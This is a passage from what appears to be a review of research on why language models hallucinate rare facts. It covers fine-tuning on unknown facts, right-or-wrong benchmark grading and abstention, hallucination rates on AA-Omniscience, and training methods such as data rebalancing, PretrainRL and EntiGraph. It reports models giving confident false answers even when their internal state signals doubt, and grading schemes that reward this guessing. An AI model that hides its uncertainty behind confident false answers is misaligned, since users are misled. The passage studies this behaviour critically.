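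The studies of features do not test the account directly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded partly known entities, which are the cases most like Orla Venn. They also defined familiarity by what the model could answer, without counting how often each name appeared in training. A better test would use an open model such as OLMo, whose training corpus researchers can search. They could choose names that appear equally often but differ in how often a given fact appears with them, then check whether the familiarity features track the frequency of the name or of the fact.

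A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the steering in other languages. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the familiarity features affected this false answer too, so the features apparently respond to the name whether or not the model associates the right fact with it.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that responds to the question as a whole. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, they compared internal states just before right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The feature that best separated the two also responds to text such as news reports in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Given a right and a wrong answer, it could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%.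 The model's internal state therefore contained some indication that its answer might be wrong, but the model answered anyway.

When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know.

### What fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches

In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, pretraining alone made small models confident about people who were absent from the training data. Post-training can add to the problem if its example answers contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. The people who write these answers have usually looked the facts up, but the model can't, so it learns to give specific answers without a basis for them.

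In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model about each fact in a set from Wikidata many times, with different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other closed-book questions.

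The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Their accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts they had learned. The table shows accuracy after training on facts of a single kind, first at the point where the model did best and then after much longer training.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | At the best point | After long training |
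|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Most of the accuracy lost in the last row was on facts the model could recall before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that are not grounded in what it has stored. Forgetting could also explain some of the loss, because the updates that store a new fact can damage old ones. The drop in accuracy was small when training stopped early, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts.

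These models had no option to abstain, so every error counted as a hallucination. The experiment shows that unknown facts in fine-tuning data make answers less accurate, but not how often those facts would cause a model that had learned to abstain to start guessing.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model answers when it guesses. Using TriviaQA and the multiple-choice test MMLU, they changed the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. The less familiar a new question was, the more closely the model's answer resembled those paired with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning.

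A model guesses when it does not know because guessing well lowers its training loss. Suppose that among the multiple-choice questions a model can't answer, B and C are each correct 40% of the time, and A and D 10% each. If the model can tell only that a question is unfamiliar, its loss is lowest when it gives the four options exactly those probabilities. That loss is about 1.19 nats per question, compared with 1.39 if it treats all four options as equally likely. The model will therefore learn to favor B and C on any unfamiliar question, including those where the answer is A or D.

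The same reasoning applies to open questions. The lowest-loss response to a new unfamiliar birthday question is a plausible date if the unfamiliar birthday questions in the training data were all answered with dates, and "I don't know" if they were all answered that way. Kang, Wallace and colleagues confirmed that relabelling the unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know" makes a model more likely to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

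An example's familiarity depends on the model as well as the text. A question about a little-known band may be familiar to a frontier model but unfamiliar to one with a billion parameters. If developers fine-tune both on the same answers, the larger model may learn to recall facts from pretraining, while the smaller one may learn to guess. Rare facts should cause most of this guessing, because a base model is most likely to lack them.

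*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports the general finding, using a controlled dataset that separates types of knowledge the earlier studies had mixed. Hallucination increased most when every training example of one type was new to the model, so a small but wholly unfamiliar category can cause more hallucination than its share of the data suggests. Learning new facts also weakened the model's attention to the names in questions. Ferrando and colleagues saw the same weak attention when the model did not know a name.

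The 2025 paper also discusses a finding from the same year by Chen Sun and colleagues that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles overshadowing, but the competing answer comes from recent training rather than a more common fact.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers could train assistants to abstain more, but Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the usual benchmarks discourage them from doing so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, random guessing earns about 2.7 points on average, with no points deducted for the roughly 997 false answers.

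Kalai and colleagues compare a model that answers when it does not know to a student who answers every exam question because wrong answers carry no penalty. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that adding a separate hallucination test would not help much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

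$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The table shows the expected score for answers of different reliability.

| Probability that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong grading | With a penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
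| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

The best policy is therefore to answer when confidence is above 75% and abstain when it is below. Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty suits every use. A player in a pub quiz loses little by guessing, but a doctor checking a dose might want a threshold of 99%, which means a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer.

The rule works only if the model can estimate p. If a model estimates that 80% of its answers are right when only 60% are, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, so a penalty in the benchmark would not get them to abstain when they should without further training.

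The argument also explains an incentive better than it explains any particular model's behaviour. Developers do not have to optimise for leaderboards, and those competing on the same leaderboards have released models that abstain at very different rates. Some benchmark makers have already changed their scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its general index of model ability, and gives avoiding hallucination on it a weight of 5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also has a separate index for models that choose between options, which scores right answers from 50 to 100 and wrong ones from 0 to 50, depending on the model's confidence. Some of the questions offer an "I don't know" option, worded in ten different ways.

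A rule meant to discourage wild guesses can also discourage answers that most users would want. Suppose a model can answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and would get 90% of the other 500 right if it tried. If it abstains on those 500, its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is zero. If it answers them, its accuracy rises to 95%, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer to all 50 questions it missed instead of abstaining. If the second part of the index is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model gets 10 of the 15 available points for abstaining and only 9.5 for answering.

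### Knowledge and abstention vary separately

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues, measures knowledge and abstention separately. Its accuracy A is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its hallucination rate H is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers incorrectly, so the share of all questions answered incorrectly is H(1 − A). The net score, A − H(1 − A), is equivalent to the penalty rule with t = 0.5, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

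Results for October 2026 show how far the two measures can diverge. The table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' results page and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, Opus's accuracy, Fable's hallucination rate and the last column are approximate values calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
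|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but on 1,000 questions, Fable would give about 200 more right answers than Argon and about 200 more wrong ones. Right-or-wrong grading ranks Fable first and Argon last. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, Argon scores far higher than Fable, though Fable might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced that penalty.

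Newer models do not always abstain more. Argon's successor, Carbon, answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, and a rate of 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

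A developer's position can also change. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. Less than a year later, Anthropic had the most accurate model, but it gave a false answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Differences like these suggest that abstention depends heavily on post-training choices, and that learning more facts is not enough to make a model abstain.

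The rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and is 4% on the current one. GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. The revision dropped easy questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. A faulty question can make a right answer look wrong, which matters more for a model that makes few errors. The published figures don't show whether this explains Argon's drop.

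AA-Omniscience shows that models with similar access to web text handle gaps in their knowledge very differently. It does not sort its questions by how often the facts appear in training text, so it does not show how these differences change from head facts to tail facts.

### Does abstention only hide ignorance?

A model can have a low hallucination rate and know almost nothing. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model whose name indicates about a billion parameters. Models of that size recall few rare facts. People who ask about obscure subjects are the most affected, because they learn nothing from such a model.

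Abstention can also hide knowledge. In another trial, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts in their fine-tuning data with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it answered about 36% correctly and about 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained to answer everything. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, but others may have been facts the model could recall only unreliably.

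Argon got 50% of the questions right on the older version of the test, five percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier and generally weaker Google model. Argon may know less, or it may decline questions that its predecessor would have answered correctly. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it credits a model only for correct answers it gives. Researchers could ask Argon the declined questions again and require an answer. If it got few of them right, its refusals would mostly reflect gaps in its knowledge.

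Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model that gave up seven right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones scores 28 points higher for every 100 questions. A person brainstorming names for a quiz might still prefer the guesses. But a false birthplace looks just like a true one, so a user has to check every answer from a model that never abstains. When a model does abstain, the user can see which facts need checking.

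The objection is strongest for facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. If a model declines as soon as its first attempt at recall fails, it can't go on to find the fact by reasoning, which often worked in Calderon and colleagues' tests. A model that reasons for longer before declining could recover more of these facts, but it could also reason its way to more false answers.

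## Trials of changing the data mix or the training objective

Developers can rebalance the training text or change the training objective to try to teach a model more of the rare facts, rather than teaching it to abstain. The most direct way is to repeat those facts in the training text, and the resources this requires are easy to estimate.

Suppose a developer wants to increase the number of exposures to each of a million facts from 10 to 1,000, and each statement of a fact takes 20 tokens. The extra text comes to 1,000,000 × 990 × 20 tokens, or about 20 billion, which is 0.2% of a training run of 10 trillion tokens. For a billion facts, it comes to about 20 trillion tokens, twice the length of the run.

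Repetition also has diminishing returns. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. If deliberate repetition worked equally well, going from 10 exposures to 100 would take 1,800 tokens per fact, and going from 100 to 1,000 would take another 18,000 for the same gain. With 20 billion tokens, the developer could take a million facts from 10 exposures to 1,000 and gain about 200,000 right answers, or take 11 million facts from 10 to 100 and gain about 1.1 million. This suggests repeating many facts a moderate number of times. Some controlled experiments suggest the opposite, because their models learned almost nothing from facts below a certain frequency.

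### Upsampling and removing duplicates

Developers rarely have a list of facts to repeat, so they usually upsample a whole source, which means showing it to the model more often than its size would imply. Wikipedia makes up only about 0.1% of OLMo-2's main pretraining mix, so nine extra passes over it would lengthen training by less than 1%. Upsampling multiplies the number of times the model sees each fact in the source by the same factor, so common facts in that source may overshadow rare ones as much as before.

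Repeating the same text can also damage a model. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly new text with a small part repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only as well as one half its size. They suspect that memorising the repeated text used up much of the model's capacity. In Miao and Kearns's experiments with biographies, repetition reduced false statements in free-form text but held back some further learning.

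Removing duplicates reduces how often a model trains on overrepresented text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. These results do not show whether the models recalled rare facts better.

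Removing duplicates could improve or worsen a model's recall of rare facts. If a third of a corpus consists of duplicates and the developer replaces them with more passes over the rest, each remaining fact appears 1.5 times as often in training. On Kandpal and colleagues' curve, that corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points in accuracy. But if a birthday appears only in one widely copied obituary, removing the copies makes it a rare fact.

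A developer can also change when the model sees each fact without changing the final corpus much, as Zucchet and colleagues did with their warm-up schedule.

### When a small share teaches almost nothing

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) describes models trained on web text mixed with varying shares of invented biographies. Below a threshold share, the models recalled almost none of the biographies, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Above it, recall rose quickly. Similarly, at a fixed share, models below a certain size learned very little, while larger ones learned most of the biographies.

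In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures to each fact were enough for a model to reach its capacity for storing facts, but those models trained only on biographies. The number of exposures needed also depends on what else the model has to learn.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and training should fill it with whatever reduces the loss most. A simplified version of the argument starts with the web text. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with the capacity M spent on it as A·M^(−α), so each extra unit of capacity helps less than the one before. Facts are different. If they are equally common and unrelated, each unit of capacity spent on them lowers the loss on the biographies by the same amount, k, until the model has stored them all. When the biographies make up a share r of the text,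 it pays to start storing them only if

$$\frac{r}{1-r}>\frac{\alpha A}{k}\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Below this threshold, the best use of all the model's capacity is to model the web text better. Just above it, learning facts becomes a better use of some of that capacity, and because the facts are all equally valuable, the model starts to learn many of them at once. The threshold also falls steeply as capacity grows. If α is between 0.3 and 0.5, a model with ten times the capacity has a threshold about 20 to 32 times lower. A small model may therefore learn almost none of the facts that a large model learns from the same mix.

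By the same argument, a developer might lower the threshold without giving the facts a larger share of the training text. One of Gu and colleagues' two remedies is to drop a random part of the biographies and repeat the rest more often. With half as many facts, each appears twice as often, which doubles k and halves the threshold. Suppose the threshold for the full set is 0.3% of the training text and the biographies make up 0.17%. The model then learns almost none of them. If the developer keeps half, the threshold falls to 0.15%, and the model can learn most of that half. Keeping 62.5% would lower the threshold only to about 0.19%, which is still too high. In the actual trial, recall also fell back when the researchers kept 62.5% of the set.

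The other remedy is to add compact versions of the facts. A 30-token sentence about one person's occupation can be cut to the name and the occupation, so the same share of the training text contains more exposures. This keeps all the facts, but someone first has to extract them from the prose. Both remedies reduce the models' general ability somewhat, as expected under the knapsack account, because capacity used for facts is unavailable for other text.

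Sharp thresholds could still produce the smooth curves found in real corpora. The invented biographies were all equally common, while real facts vary enormously in frequency. If each kind of fact has its own threshold, a corpus study that averages over thousands of them will find a gradual rise. A developer who spreads a small amount of extra text over millions of facts could then leave all of them below their thresholds, and the calculation based on the smooth curve would not reveal this.

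### Why small models lose what they rarely see

The knapsack account describes the best use of capacity but not how training arrives at it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), using tasks instead of facts. Their simplest models learned 32 tasks, some common and some rare, which involved predicting numbers from other numbers. Each task required many features, and a feature's value to the model was the frequency of its task multiplied by how much it helped with that task. They proved that a model with room for N features does best to keep the N most valuable.

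Suppose that one task makes up 99% of the data and a rare task makes up the other 1%, and that in each task the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's ninth feature is worth 0.99/81, or about 0.0122, and its tenth is worth 0.0099. The rare task's first feature is worth 0.01, which falls between the two. A model with room for only nine features therefore does best by ignoring the rare task, even though a single feature would solve much of it. In the experiments, training for ten times as many steps brought no further improvement.

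To see how models forget the rare task, the researchers withheld it for up to 1,280 steps and then showed a concentrated batch of it, keeping its overall frequency the same. The small models learned a little from each batch but lost it once training on the common tasks resumed. The large models kept most of what they learned, so their gains built up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to interference. A large model learns the common tasks well enough that further training on them produces only weak updates, which don't overwrite what it learned about the rare task, whereas a small model never finishes learning the common tasks, so its updates stay strong enough to do so.

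This would connect the capacity account to the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured between exposures. If the account carries over to facts, a model forgets a rare fact because it can still use the same parameters to better predict common text. A larger model would then forget less, and a developer could space exposures further apart. The evidence for language models is encouraging but indirect. When the researchers pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text containing new tasks at controlled frequencies, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. These results may not extend to facts such as birthdays, because each example of a task helps to reveal a shared pattern and a birthday has no such pattern to learn.

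### Dropping facts so that others fit

Removing some facts from the training text may help a model recall more facts overall when it can't store them all. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) showed that a model's factual accuracy falls below what its capacity allows whenever the facts contain more information than it can store. The shortfall is larger when some facts appear more often than others.

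Accuracy can suffer because partial knowledge of a fact often isn't enough to answer correctly. Suppose a model has to learn which of 100 equally common majors each person studied, but has room for only half of the information. If it stores 3.3 of the 6.6 bits for everyone, it narrows each person's major down to ten possibilities and is right 10% of the time. If it uses the same capacity to store all 6.6 bits for half of the people and nothing for the rest, it is right slightly more than 50% of the time.

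Ye and colleagues select data by the training loss alone, so they don't need to list the facts or count how often each appears. According to a plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up capacity but can't be learned, and emphasises rarer facts that the model can learn. This leaves fewer facts in the training data and makes their frequencies more even. On partly artificial data, the method raised accuracy to the capacity limit. The researchers also pretrained a model with 110 million parameters on a Wikipedia corpus with labelled entities. It memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities with the selected data as with the full corpus, and the summary reports no harm to its general language ability.

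The small model also matched one with 1.3 billion parameters that had trained on the full corpus. This is less impressive than it sounds, because under ordinary training the larger model learned only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one. With more than ten times the parameters, it should have had room for many more, so something other than capacity must have limited it, perhaps too few exposures to each fact. For a model like that, dropping facts from the training data would help mainly by freeing training time to repeat the rest.

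Pruning also ensures that the model never learns the dropped facts. This does no harm if the model would not have learned them anyway, but a user may still ask about them. The training loss does not measure importance, so a rare drug interaction and the catalogue number of an obscure record can look equally unlearnable. Pruning may also remove the kind of one-off examples that helped Uzunoglu and colleagues' models make scientific discoveries.

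*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes both the effect of pruning and the threshold share to limited memory, because changing the data mix changes how much each unit of capacity reduces the loss. If so, rebalancing helps small models most. Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity estimates suggest that a frontier model has room for far more facts, and nobody has published a trial of pruning at that scale.

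### When more repetition makes recall worse

The accounts based on capacity imply that extra exposures to a fact can hurt the model's other knowledge but should not hurt recall of the fact itself. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, report that they can. The team took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, removed passages that already stated them from a corpus of educational web pages, and inserted each fact a fixed number of times, from 10 to 10,000. They then trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 58 billion tokens of this text. As the number of insertions F increased, performance P on questions about the facts first rose and then fell:

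$$P(F)=a\,F^{\,b}\,e^{-cF}$$

The constants a, b and c differ between models. F^b represents the benefit of repetition and e^(−cF) the harm. Raising F by 1% increases F^b by about b% and reduces e^(−cF) by about cF%, so performance peaks at F = b/c, where these percentages are equal. The researchers call the drop beyond this point memory collapse. At high frequencies, some models did worse than with no insertions.

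If b is 0.2 and c is 0.0005, performance peaks at 400 insertions. The model reaches 76% of its best performance at 40 insertions, but only 26% at 4,000. If the formula is right, a developer who is unsure of the best frequency should err on the low side.

Larger models peaked at lower frequencies. Lv and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula, which predicts the best frequency for a large model from experiments on small ones:

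$$F(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E,\qquad C=6ND$$

C is the amount of computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, α and E are fitted constants. The formula works only if the number of tokens stays the same. With 75 or 100 billion tokens instead of 58 billion, the peak moved to a higher frequency, which the researchers attribute to longer gaps between exposures. The formula predicts a lower frequency instead, because more tokens mean more computation. A developer would therefore have to repeat the small experiments for each length of training.

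The first formula also fails at the extremes. The test offered four possible answers, so a model that has learned none of the facts should score about 25% by guessing. The formula instead gives a score of zero when there are no insertions and approaches zero when there are very many. The researchers chose it from five candidates because it fitted best, with an R² of 0.97 against 0.60 to 0.90 for the others. It is a reasonable summary of the range they tested, but there is little reason to trust it far outside that range.

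The cause of the collapse is unclear. At 10,000 insertions of about ten tokens each, the facts make up nearly 3 billion tokens, or around 5% of the corpus, all in a handful of sentence patterns such as "The capital of X is Y". The test uses questions about the same facts. A model might learn to complete the repeated sentence perfectly but become worse at using the fact elsewhere, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models, when trained on one biography per person, could recite the biographies but not answer questions about them. Lv and colleagues tried 10 and 100 different wordings per fact and found little benefit except in the smallest models. But they used only 100 insertions per fact, so the result is weak evidence about what happens past the peak.

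Allen-Zhu and Li saw no such collapse between 100 and 1,000 exposures, and their models kept storing more. Their biographies were more varied and their models were trained only on those biographies, so both results can hold. For a real corpus, the safest reading is that thousands of near-identical copies of a sentence are a poor way to teach a fact.

### Lowering the probability of likely false answers

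Rebalancing raises the probability of the right answer by showing it to the model more often. Liu and colleagues' method, PretrainRL, also lowers the probability of competing wrong answers. *Self-improving Pretraining* too aims to address factual errors during pretraining, but it uses post-trained models to train better ones.

PretrainRL first identifies the wrong answers a base model is most likely to give. It gives the model a question and uses beam search to produce a ranked list of complete answers, extending several of the most probable partial answers at each token instead of just one. For each type of question, such as who composed a piece of music, Liu and colleagues remove the true answers, count the remaining ones and keep the 20 most frequent. This pool approximates the common facts that displace rare ones, and it can be built without access to the pretraining corpus.

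Each training question then comes with its true answer and five false ones drawn at random from the pool. The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use in post-training to teach a model which of two responses people prefer. For a true answer o_w and a false answer o_l, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right)$$

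Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training began, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds.

The loss depends only on how much the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. If the true answer stays at 0.1% while the false one falls from 50% to 0.05%, the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.41. The model is still no more likely to give the true answer, and the probability lost by the false answer can go to another false one.

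The last step deals with this by adding the ordinary next-token loss on the true answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PretrainRL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$$

λ is the weight on continued training (CT). The preference loss makes the popular false answers less likely, and continued training makes the true one more likely. The table shows accuracy on PopQA with each part alone and with both.

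| Base model | Before | Preference loss only | Continued training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

For Qwen3-8B, continued training accounts for about 22 of the 32 points gained, and the preference loss adds the other 10. Used alone, the preference loss made all three models worse, as the example above suggests it would. When the researchers drew the false answers from the most popular answers in the dataset instead of the ones the model itself tended to give, Qwen3-8B scored 35.5%, lower than with no preference loss.

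The Llama results are harder to interpret because continued training on the right answers cut the model's accuracy by ten points on PopQA but nearly doubled it, from 27.6% to 53.2%, on a second set of questions from Wikidata. All the methods used the same training settings, which may have suited Llama badly on PopQA. If so, better settings for continued training could close some of the gap to the full method.

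### Trained on the test questions

Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same PopQA questions they later used to test them. They removed some ambiguous questions, repeated the remaining 13,000 or so three times, and don't mention holding any back for testing. The scores therefore measure how well a model learns a given list of facts, and Qwen3-8B still got half of them wrong. The paper's comparison of this score with those of commercial models is unfair because those models had no such training.

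A method that reduced overshadowing in general, by training the model to give more weight to the subject of a question, should also help with rare facts outside the training list. The experiment does not test this, and an earlier result is discouraging: Kang and Choi found that fine-tuning on some rare facts did not improve recall of others.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the model may have had little to recover. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the base model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among 50 candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model still had some memory of the fact, but a probability that small is hardly distinguishable from ignorance, and a model could produce "Yungay Province" from the name in the question alone.

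To check whether PretrainRL damaged other abilities, the researchers ran Qwen3-4B on five standard tests before and after the training, and compared it with a copy that had gone through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before | PretrainRL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 50.8 | 49.1 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 52.4 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
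| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 81.0 | 0.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.8 | 66.1 | 4.0 |

A loss of 5.7 points on BBH is noticeable, although the paper reports no noticeable decline. It is still much smaller than the collapse after supervised fine-tuning. Some of that collapse may come from the format, since a model trained only on answers of a few words may stop writing out the steps that a mathematics problem needs. The comparison also omits the most relevant baseline, a model with continued training alone, so it cannot show whether the preference loss protects other abilities or harms them. The paper does not report these tests for the larger models.

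### Would changing the corpus add new biases?

Liu and colleagues argue against fixing the imbalance by altering the corpus, because this can introduce new biases. Their one piece of evidence comes from continued training alone, which amounts to adding exposures to rare facts. After this training, the average probability that Qwen3-4B gave to right answers on the Wikidata questions fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. They take this as a sign that strengthening some facts suppresses others.

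The evidence is weak. The average covers only questions where the right answer appears in the model's list of candidates, and continued training raised the share of such questions from 67% to 79%. Newly found answers with tiny probabilities would lower the average, but only to about 3.7%, so they can't explain the whole drop. More importantly, accuracy on the same questions rose from 20.7% to 37.4%, and for Llama 3 8B the average probability more than doubled. The models had also trained on these questions, so the figures don't measure what happened to facts outside the training list.

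A better argument for the objection is that the frequencies in a corpus contain information. Suppose 90% of the insurance companies in a corpus have their headquarters in London, and a developer repeats the facts about the others until they make up half of the statements about insurers' headquarters. A model that learns these frequencies will give London a probability of only 50% when asked about an unfamiliar insurer, although 90% would be right. The repetition improves the model's recall of the exceptions but makes its guesses about unfamiliar insurers less well calibrated.

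PretrainRL is open to the same criticism. It changes how often the model sees certain facts by repeating each one three times, and it goes further by training the model directly against popular answers. If London is often among the false answers, the model learns to give London a lower probability for any question of that type. Liu and colleagues did not test common facts separately or examine how the model answers when it has no information about the subject. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on a corpus with more even fact frequencies and another copy with PretrainRL, then test both on subjects that neither had trained on.

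## Trials of adding facts by further training or looking them up

Rebalancing changes how often a model is trained on sentences already in its corpus. If a rare fact appears in just one sentence, rebalancing can only repeat that sentence. Developers can instead train the model on newly generated text about the fact, or let the model look the fact up in an external source.

### Why repeating a sentence teaches so little

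Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that upsampling a source achieves little, because a model that sees the same text too often overfits to it.

Suppose a web page lists the winners of an award by year. After many training passes over the page, the model gives the 2010 winner's name a probability of 99%, because it has learned which name follows the 2009 winner's. The name then adds only 0.01 nats to the loss, so further passes hardly change the parameters. Without the list in its context, the model might still give the right name a probability of only 5% after the words "The award for 2010 went to". In that sentence, the name adds 3 nats to the loss, and the updates that reduce this loss teach the model to recall the name from the year.

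In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 3 8B with repeated passes over 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tuned the number of passes and the share of ordinary web text in the mix, but the model did worse on questions about the texts than before. They suggest that training on such a narrow set of texts harmed the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

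### Generating new text from a small source

Their alternative, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write a much larger corpus about the same texts. The model first extracts entities from each document, such as people, places and concepts. For each pair or triplet of entities, it then writes a passage about how they are related in that document. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets, so it can produce 1,330 different passages. Using so many combinations makes the passages more varied, because the model would otherwise repeat itself.

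GPT-4 Turbo expanded the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through this corpus, mixed with some web text, and tested it on 4,609 four-choice questions. The table also shows how models did with access to the source texts. The Llama models had to search for relevant passages, while the GPT models received the whole relevant article.

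| Model | From memory | With the source texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Training Llama produced 80% of the gain that it got from searching the texts. This gain can't have come only from GPT-4's existing knowledge, because the trained Llama did better from memory than GPT-4 did. When Llama could also search the texts, training raised its accuracy by only about two points. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors came from the 8-billion-parameter model's limited reading comprehension.

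Plain paraphrasing helped much less. Accuracy rose so slowly with more paraphrases that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same method, again attributes the slow gain to a lack of diversity.

In another test, the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, asked them to summarise the articles from memory, and counted the false statements. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw texts mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims.

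### Rearranging what the source contains

Rewriting adds no new information, so Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of why it helps. In their model, a source states some relations between entities, and training on the source teaches exactly those. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, the model learns both connections but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph picks pairs of entities at random, looks for a chain of stated relations between them, and writes down the connections it finds. After enough rewriting, the share of all possible connections that the model has learned approaches

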